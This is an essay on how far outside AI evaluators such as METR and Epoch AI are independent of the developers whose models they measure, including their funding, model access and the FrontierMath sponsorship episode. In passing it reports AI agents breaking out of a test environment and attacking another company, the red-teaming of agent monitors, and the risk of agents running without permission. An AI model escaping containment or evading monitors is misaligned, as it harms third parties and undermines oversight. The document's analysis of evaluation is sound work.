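# The independence of organisations that track AI progress, and who funds them

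## Who tracks AI progress from outside the companies, and what independence means

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish test results for their own models, usually on the day of release. Much of the public evidence about AI progress comes from a few small organisations outside these companies, which publish their own measurements of how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. METR, one of the most prominent, had around 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard.

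Outside organisations are useful for tracking AI progress because a company has reasons to flatter its product or, when it wants to impress investors and legislators, to make it sound more formidable than it is. But these organisations need the companies to give them models to test, sometimes before public release, and a lot of computing time to run the tests. They also need someone to pay their staff. People inside and outside the field disagree about how far these needs compromise the measurements.

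### The organisations and their evidence

Epoch AI and Stanford University's AI Index work mostly from public data. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, keeps databases of models, the computing power used to train them, and data centres. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses many benchmarks, or standard test sets, to estimate a single score for each model. The AI Index is a yearly report of figures on research, investment and benchmark results, most of them from other people's work.

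METR, the ARC Prize Foundation and Artificial Analysis get their evidence by running tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gives AI agents tasks in software, security and research and records which ones they finish. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has no connection with that centre, writes puzzles that people can solve without special training, and keeps some of them hidden so that no model can have seen the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs benchmarks on released models, combines the results into an index and compares the models' prices and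 speeds.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government, with a public budget and its own technical staff. It has standing that a non-profit lacks, though developers have given it unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It also works with sister institutes abroad, and in 2025 it led a joint test of AI agents with Singapore's institute.

This sorting is rough. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both run some open-source benchmarks on models after release, though the wider community more often cites other figures, according to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*. METR tests models both before and after release. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before launch in the autumn of 2025, which required OpenAI's cooperation. In the same months it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.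 An organisation's dependence on developers can therefore vary greatly from one result to the next.

### Level, rate and acceleration

People arguing about AI progress often confuse how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving, and whether that speed is rising. For example, suppose the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour in January, 2 hours in July and 4 hours the following January. The level of capability at the end is 4 hours, and the rate of improvement is one doubling every six months.

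The horizon gained one hour in the first half-year and two in the second, so a plot on ordinary axes bends upward and looks like acceleration. It is plain exponential growth. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d the doubling time, then after a time t

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

and on a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope 1/d. Acceleration, in the sense that matters for AI forecasts, means that d shrinks. Had the horizon gone from 1 to 2 hours in six months and then from 2 to 4 in three, progress would have accelerated.

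Claims that AI progress is accelerating are much more sensitive to measurement error than claims about its current level. If the tester in the same steady series slightly underrates the middle model, reporting 1.6 hours when the true figure is 2, the first doubling time comes out at nearly nine months and the second at about four and a half. A 20% error in one measurement has made the doubling time appear to halve. Detecting a change in the rate takes at least three measurements, and an error in the middle one lengthens one doubling time and shortens the other. So it matters a good deal who took the measurements and whether they had any reason to prefer one answer.

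METR's best-known finding, as Business Standard reports it, is that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years, which implies roughly ten doublings, or growth of more than a thousandfold. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Unlike METR's finding, which is a rate, this is a claim of acceleration, and it comes from the head of an AI company. Outsiders can check it by watching the doubling time, or by measuring directly how much AI speeds up the people who use it. METR has tried the second approach with a randomised trial of software developers, first with 16 developers and 246 tasks and then with around 40 developers, though software development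 is only part of AI research.

### Four ties

Money, access, control of publication, and people can each tie a tracking organisation to a developer.

Funding includes fees, contracts, grants and investments, as well as in-kind support such as free model access and usage credits. Epoch AI has done paid work for developers. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies" (quoted in WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026, a report by the US broadcaster NPR). An assessor may also have unrelated business with the company it assesses. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its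 AI tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

Evaluators that take no money from AI developers depend on them mainly for access. The developer decides who may test an unreleased model, and for how long. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An organisation that counts data centres from public records avoids this pressure but gets less detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad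 result.

A company with a veto over publication can stop a report, while one with a redaction right can only remove specified information, such as trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. If a report mentions no problem, a reader who does not know the contract terms cannot tell whether there was none or the company kept it out.

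The last kind of tie, through people, is harder to address in a contract. Barnes came to METR from the developers, and in 2025 METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for anyone moving between industry and audit work, in either direction. But the developers employ many of the people who know how to test these systems, so a strict rule against hiring former employees would make evaluators more independent but could easily make them less competent. Expertise was one of four requirements Anthropic set for its outside evaluators in October 2026, alongside financial and operational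 independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

An organisation can reduce one kind of dependence while increasing another. METR refuses money from AI companies but still needs access to their models. UK AISI has government funding, but it has also depended on developers' consent for early access, and a government has political interests that a charity does not.

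### A definition and a standard

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) give the most careful definition of independent evaluation in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, although the paper addresses a rather different problem. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. They call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, "without undue influence" from the systems' developers or from whoever supplies the testing infrastructure. They also require that the evaluators can run and repeat the tests, and that their institution lasts long enough to keep assessing over time. All three conditions are necessary on their account, so an evaluator who is free to publish but loses access to the model next month does not qualify.

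The word "undue" is open to interpretation, since the definition does not forbid every payment from a developer. But under this definition, it matters who can take the resources away. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period of funding, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider may withdraw them. By that reasoning, METR's donations leave it more independent than its free model access does.

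In the African cases that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. The researchers concede that this pattern comes from a few cases and follows partly from their definition, which already counts the ability to run and repeat tests as independence. The pattern is still a useful warning for frontier AI, where the best-qualified evaluator may write every task and still need the developer to supply the model.

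For a single evaluation, the closest thing to a working standard is AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published it in 2025, with the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz of the non-profit Transluce, as lead author. Adan and colleagues list its four minimum conditions:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they can examine its internals.
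- **Resources.** They have enough computing power for repeated and exploratory testing, and enough time.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.
- **Methodological transparency.** They disclose how they carried out the evaluation.

Evaluators defend some limits on transparency. In a piece that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous details, such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats, to prevent misuse and keep test material out of training data.

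AEF-1 is voluntary, and several organisations have adopted it. Its main effect so far seems to be to make shortfalls visible to readers, because it includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and in the end got four. According to NPR, the standard's guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, but AEF-1 did not require OpenAI to wait.

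METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and staff of METR and Epoch AI are among the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. So the people writing the rules on independence are, to a fair extent, the people who will be judged by them. Their involvement is understandable, because few others know where the pressure on evaluators comes from. But while evaluators have good reason to demand more time and access, they have less reason to write a rule that their own funding or hiring would break. None of AEF-1's four headline conditions concerns an evaluator's donors or recruitment, though its questions on conflicts of interest may reveal problems with either. The standard also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation could meet it repeatedly and still depend on a single funder to survive.

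### The pledges of September 2026

Until 2026 this topic mostly interested specialists. Outside evaluators typically tested a model through a remote connection and never saw the developer's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exception to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The next came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

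Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, because of that incident and the acceleration he claimed to see. He argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access like an employee's. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination among governments worldwide. Those two depend on other parties, but Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised evaluators the same level of access at his company. However, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted, he did not endorse the whole plan.

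The proposal changed why an evaluator's independence matters. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. To believe that a company is holding back, rivals, investors and governments would have to trust the evaluators inside it, and the company chooses those evaluators.

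Objections came within days. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. On 18 September more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day and said it would pay for the work directly. The letter's conditions would allow that payment if it did not depend on the findings. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with those conditions, unless "significant" is interpreted loosely.

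Anthropic then gave six METR employees access to its internal systems in October, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. In September he had listed their duties as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping assess whether models and training processes are aligned, meaning that the systems pursue what their developers intend. He did not include measuring the speed of progress. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check compliance with commitments on pace, but they would also need a trustworthy acceleration indicator, in addition to access to the company.

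## The case for refusing money from AI developers

METR tries to make its measurements trustworthy mainly by controlling who pays for them. It is funded by donations, does not charge developers for assessing their models, and turns down gifts from developers' employees. METR's *Featured Research* says of its risk assessments that METR "does not accept compensation for this work". The case for this policy holds even if paid evaluators are honest, because fees could still influence some of the many small judgements that go into a measurement, such as whether to count a run in which the model may have cheated.

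### From ARC Evals to a separate charity

METR was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from 2022 until late 2023, under the name ARC Evals. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, ran the centre, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a standalone non-profit under its present name, according to METR's *Updates*. It had assessed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, so it worked with both companies before it became a separate organisation.

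METR has tightened its donation rule. It was once open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" extend the ban to gifts that a fund or foundation makes on an employee's advice, which is how rich people often give.

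But the wording mentions only employees, not investors or former employees who have kept their shares. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations that METR staff helped to write.

### Who pays for METR's work

METR's first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, in 2024. METR also names these supporters:

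- **Foundations:** the Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Expa.org.
- **Pooled funds and recommenders:** Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine money from many donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants.
- **Individuals:** David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman and people from the trading firm Jane Street.
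- **Government:** the UK AI Security Institute.

METR sells one service, which is advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The office is the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, and its contract provides a small part of METR's income. A regulator may have its own preferences about what an evaluator finds, but it does not sell the models.

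ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filing, shows that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, its first full year as a separate charity. Contributions made up 99.7% of its revenue, and investment income made up the rest. METR reported no income from services, which fits its claim that it charges developers nothing and suggests that the European contract started later. It spent $8.2 million and kept $5.4 million.

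It is harder to tell how many donors gave the $13.6 million. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a commercial database of charities, lists three grants to METR in 2024, from ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It puts the largest at a little over $4.5 million and the median at $184,000. If those figures are right, one grant supplied about a third of the year's contributions, and the three together totalled at most about $4.9 million. All three organisations can pass on other people's money, so the largest grant may have come from one donor or from dozens.

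METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is more than five times the contributions it recorded for the whole of 2024, but commitments are promises to pay, often in instalments over several years. If donors pay the $71 million over two years, it comes to $35.5 million a year. Over five years, it comes to $14.2 million a year, barely more than the 2024 figure.

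Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the figure to "annualized" commitments of $142 million. This assumes that METR would raise as much again in the next six months, and readers could mistake the result for a yearly budget. METR's earlier funding request gives a better sense of scale. In November 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The new commitments would cover that amount for almost five years, but METR's plans have since grown. It now also wants to investigate incidents and track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

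### The conflict of interest policy

METR's public commitments on conflicts of interest in general are less strict than its ban on company money. METR says its highest priority is to assess companies accurately and impartially. It says it will mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and, in its report on the company concerned, disclose any that remain. This short statement links to a longer policy and does not itself set rules on shares, former employers, personal relationships or when a staff member must step aside. Readers can rely on the ban on company money without knowing anything about the individuals who did the work, but because METR commits to mitigating conflicts only "where possible", they have to trust its judgement about which ones it could have avoided.

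In one report, METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this passage and praises its candour, but argues that if METR were held to the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

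Other published rules are more specific. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which rules out the most direct personal stake. AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment, though Bak-Coleman argues that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The last of these is a serious gap in METR's model too, because a charity can refuse all of a developer's money and still employ researchers who hope to work for that developer.

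### Why the source of the money might matter

METR argues that "a wide range of independent donors" keeps its evaluations trustworthy. It does not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A company that pays for an assessment can decline to pay for the next one. The evaluator knows this even if the company never makes a threat, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably, and may do so without noticing. Funding from many people who do not care how the company looks largely removes that reason.

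Suppose an evaluator gets its $12 million budget from three developers, who each pay $4 million. A report that angers one of them puts a third of the budget at risk. If the money came instead from forty donors giving $300,000 each, losing one would cost the evaluator 2.5% of its budget, and none of the donors would be selling the product the report criticised.

In the example, the organisation is protected because each donor is small and because no donor has a stake in the finding. The evidence that METR has the first protection is fairly weak. If Impala's figures are right, METR's largest grant in 2024 was about as big a share of its income as each developer's fee in the example. The argument therefore rests mostly on the second protection, and a few large donors would be acceptable if they had no interest in the findings about a developer. Critics say some of METR's donors do have an interest,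 and connect them to one another and to investors in Anthropic. Having several donors offers little protection if they would all leave for the same reason.

Donors can also stop giving when a grant ends. An evaluator that has to ask for renewal each year may start to write for its donors, who in METR's case mostly worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The length of the $71 million in commitments therefore matters as much as the amount, because donors who have promised money for four years have much less influence over an evaluator's next report than donors who will soon decide whether to renew.

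METR also argues that donations let it choose its own research. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside those companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded, for the industry as a whole, that they plausibly could on a small scale. A single company would have had little reason to buy such a study of itself and its competitors. A company that sells AI coding tools might have paid for METR's randomised trial of them, but it would probably have stopped funding the work soon after learning that experienced open-source developers overestimated how much the tools helped them.

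This seems to me the more secure of METR's two arguments, because readers can check it against what METR has published, whereas pressure on an evaluator's judgement leaves little evidence.

### The exception for free tokens

METR refuses money from AI developers, but says that it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers charge most business customers by the token. Testing an AI agent uses a great many tokens because the agent may work for hours on one task, and the evaluator has to repeat the task to get a reliable success rate.

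Research and engineering go well beyond testing the donor's own model. METR's policy would forbid it from accepting cash from Anthropic, even if it spent the cash on using Claude to write software. Free tokens for the same purpose would leave METR's budget in nearly the same position, because it could spend the money it saved on salaries.

The argument against fees also applies to free tokens. Adan and colleagues treat these credits as less secure than grants because the developer can withdraw them and the evaluator knows it. They draw on Meredith Whittaker, who argued in 2021 that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might lead to their losing access, even when nobody censors them. In a fictional story by Bak-Coleman, an evaluator fears that a critical report will mean no invitation to the next evaluation. An evaluator that could not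 do its work without Anthropic's free tokens would fail a strict reading of Anthropic's own requirement of financial and operational independence.

How serious the problem is depends on whether METR could replace what AI developers give it. METR could use donations to buy tokens for released models, but no donor can buy it access to an unreleased one. Having many suppliers does not help much either. If one of forty donors leaves, the others can make up the difference, but if OpenAI withdraws an unreleased model, Anthropic cannot supply it instead. For any finding about an unreleased model, METR therefore depends on the company it is assessing.

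METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download and run. METR could have tested many of the other models alone, but only after release and without the non-public information that some of the assessments used.

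The biggest gap in METR's account of its finances is that its statement about funding gives neither the number of tokens nor their value. If the tokens would cost, for illustration, $200,000 a year, METR could easily pay for them and end the argument. If they would cost $10 million, also an illustrative figure, developers would be giving METR nearly as much support as all its donors did in 2024. Other relevant information may not be public either. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and the subjects covered include its funding and its relationships with developers.

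METR does not deny the incentive to stay on good terms with developers, and it mentions the tokens in the same sentence as its refusal of company funding. It calls independent funding only part of how it keeps its research accurate. These statements are a fair reply to anyone who accuses METR of hiding the arrangement, but they don't show how much it depends on the tokens. METR could easily publish a yearly value for each developer's tokens, unless the developers objected. Paying for tokens on released models would cost more, but METR would then depend on developers only for the models it cannot get any other way.

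### What the refusal costs

A person who can evaluate a frontier model can often get a job building one. METR therefore competes for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world, and it has told donors that its fundraising limits its hiring. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But as a charity it can't offer shares, as developers can, and those shares may become worth far more than the salary.

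Pay made up about half of METR's spending in 2024 ($4.1 million of $8.2 million). The highest salary in ProPublica's summary was about $244,000, though several people also received pay from a related organisation. METR has found hiring easier more recently. In its report for March to June 2026, it credited donors' generosity, along with strong interest from candidates, for a round of hiring that included researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. High pay also helps protect independence, since a researcher who is content at METR has less reason to please a future employer.

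The harder problem for METR is growth, because each extra assessment costs it money and brings in none. It has to persuade donors before it can expand, whereas an evaluator that charges fees earns more by doing more assessments and can use the money to hire. Embedded evaluation makes this limit much tighter because it takes so many people. Six METR employees, about a sixth of its staff, have access to Anthropic's systems. Teams of that size at all five companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) would need 30 people, leaving almost nobody to measure time horizons or do other research.

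METR could hire more people with the new commitments, but other evaluators will probably do much of this work. Anthropic already uses SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Accenture charges Anthropic for its work. METR itself refuses fees from developers, but it cannot supply enough unpaid evaluation for the whole industry, so developers that want more will have to pay someone else for it.

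## The case for disclosed contracts with AI developers

Epoch AI accepts money from the companies whose models it measures. It tries to protect its findings by setting conditions on paid work and disclosing its clients. Taking the money is practical because good measurements are expensive and AI developers can easily afford them. But readers can only take a payment into account if they know about it when they see the result, and they learned late about the payment for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known benchmark.

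### The conditions on paid work

Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, according to *Funders*, its public list of donors and clients. It also works for AI developers, governments, and companies that AI affects, such as investment and energy firms. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the project would improve Epoch AI's own understanding, and whether it could learn from the partner. It also asks whether it can publish the work, whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, and whether the price is fair.

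Epoch AI considers a fair price to be at least what an industry consultant would charge, because otherwise its donors would subsidise the client. METR's policy has this drawback, since its donors pay to assess models owned by some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI puts any profit back into its mission, mainly public research, so a developer's fee can help pay for work that no developer would have ordered.

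Most of these conditions are preferences. Epoch AI gives priority to work it can publish, but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Its firmest promise is to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes four frontier developers:

- **OpenAI:** development of the FrontierMath benchmark (2024/25), an audit of FrontierMath's data (2026) and a verifier for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026).
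- **Google DeepMind:** a joint report (2024/25), model evaluations (2025) and a test of the AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research (2026).
- **xAI:** model evaluations (2025).
- **Anthropic:** a small pilot for a new benchmark (2024).

Epoch AI gives no prices, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI has returned twice since the first contract, but they can't tell whether its fees make up 1% of Epoch AI's income or 20%. The other clients and partners include the hedge fund Bridgewater, an investment arm of Sequoia Capital, the European AI Office and the British government.

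Epoch AI's test of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 is a good example of the conditions in practice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, xAI paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, but Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and committed to publishing the result whatever it was. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 hardest problems (2%).

The same notes show that scoring involves a lot of judgement. Epoch AI capped the length of Grok 4's answers at a level xAI had recommended. Network errors interrupted eight of the 48 problems, and because the work was urgent, Epoch AI sent those straight to scoring, where they would usually count as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%, though its record on the other 40 makes that very unlikely. The interrupted problems went against the company that was paying, and readers know about them because Epoch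 AI disclosed them.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is reasonable financial planning, but it gives Epoch AI a stake in what it measures. Chip stocks are a reason to prefer the conclusion that AI as a whole is growing fast, whereas a contract with OpenAI could be a reason to favour one company. The effect on any one estimate is probably tiny, since few reports could move the share price of a large chipmaker. If a listed company such as Google's parent adopted a rule like Anthropic's ban on equity, the portfolio might break it, depending on which stocks Epoch AI holds. Epoch AI doesn't name them.

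### One donor and many small ones

Epoch AI publishes the amounts of its larger gifts, so outsiders can work out how much it depends on each donor. Its biggest supporter is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund. Adding up the gifts with stated amounts, from June 2022 to October 2026, gives these totals:

| Donor | Total of stated gifts |
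|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |
| **All stated gifts** | **$50,056,707** |

Coefficient Giving gave $47,845,707 of the $50,056,707, or 95.6%. Nearly half of its giving was a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026, but without that month's gifts its share is still about 93%.

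The figure is a share of the gifts whose amounts Epoch AI states, not of its whole income. It leaves out contract income, gifts below $70,000, and a Schmidt Sciences grant of undisclosed size. These omissions would have to total about $9.8 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to 80%. That is possible over four years, but it would be more than four times what all the other listed donors gave combined.

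A total over several years can also make it hard to see that an organisation depended heavily on one funder in a single year. In 2024, when Epoch AI was building FrontierMath, its stated gifts came to $4.2 million. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI paid $2 million for the benchmark that year. That would be about 4% of all the money since 2022, but nearly a third of the money in 2024. Epoch AI could let readers check for this by publishing its annual contract income from each developer.

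Epoch AI is in a weak position by the reasoning METR applies to its own donations, because it does not have a wide range of donors. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, the others could not make up the loss. Contracts partly remedy this, because income from banks, governments, energy researchers and rival developers doesn't depend on one foundation's opinion of Epoch AI. How much it matters that one donor gives most of the donations depends on whether that donor cares what Epoch AI finds. Critics doubt that Coefficient Giving is indifferent, because it has links to investors in Anthropic.

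In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI one of the smaller grants, a $600,000 compute budget that can replace free credits from developers.

### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch AI kept almost all the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. A program marks the answers. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write the hardest problems, the answer to each of those had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible. At launch, the best models solved about 2% of FrontierMath.

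Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and settled on OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or solutions to anyone else. It also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

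These terms protected Epoch AI's editorial independence in the usual sense, because OpenAI could not block a bad score. But they let OpenAI, one of the companies whose models were being tested, see most of the answers beforehand and decide when the public would learn that it had paid.

Before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI as its sponsor, but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December 2024. That day OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. Epoch AI added a footnote to its research paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. For about six weeks, then, readers had seen FrontierMath as a test with no developer behind it, and they learned of OpenAI's support on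 the day OpenAI announced a record score.

The footnote did not mention ownership or access to the solutions. Both became public in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had been working without knowing about OpenAI's involvement, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

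By Epoch AI's own account, its contract allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the project, as long as it did not name the company. It told some of them but not others. The contract therefore prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI alone was responsible for many of the mathematicians not knowing that any AI company was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director and later a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, apologised. He wrote that Epoch AI "should have pushed harder" for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked.

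### The promise not to train on the problems

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's longer clarification, published soon afterwards, explained who owned the problems and who could see them but didn't mention this agreement. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept it, and a spoken promise is much harder to enforce than a clause in the contract.

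The promise was also too narrow, because a developer can gain from a private test without training on it. If its researchers try ten versions of a training method and keep the one that scores best on FrontierMath, the final model will be unusually good at FrontierMath, even though it has never seen the answers. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the materials. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

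The held-out set was supposed to make such assurances unnecessary. Epoch AI would notice if a model did much better on the problems OpenAI had solutions to than on those it did not have solutions to. But the set was not finished in January 2025. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems still in development.

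The economist Paul Romer thought even a finished held-out set would be worthless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would have the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them, like a rich student who gets the exam questions early and hires help to prepare the answers. He also disagreed with Glazer's view that OpenAI had no reason to lie about its score. Romer argued that a lie ends a scientist's career when someone discovers it, but a company racing to dominate a market only needs the lie to last until it has an unbeatable lead.

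Romer was right that the set could not rule out deliberate cheating, but paying mathematicians to solve the problems would take a conspiracy, and a test set that catches carelessness can still be worth having. The more ordinary weakness is the set's small size. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems with solutions and 10% on the 50 without, the gap would be about three times the typical variation from chance, so it would stand out. If the scores were 15% and 10%, the gap would be no bigger than the typical variation, and nobody could tell a modest unfair advantage from luck.

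### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

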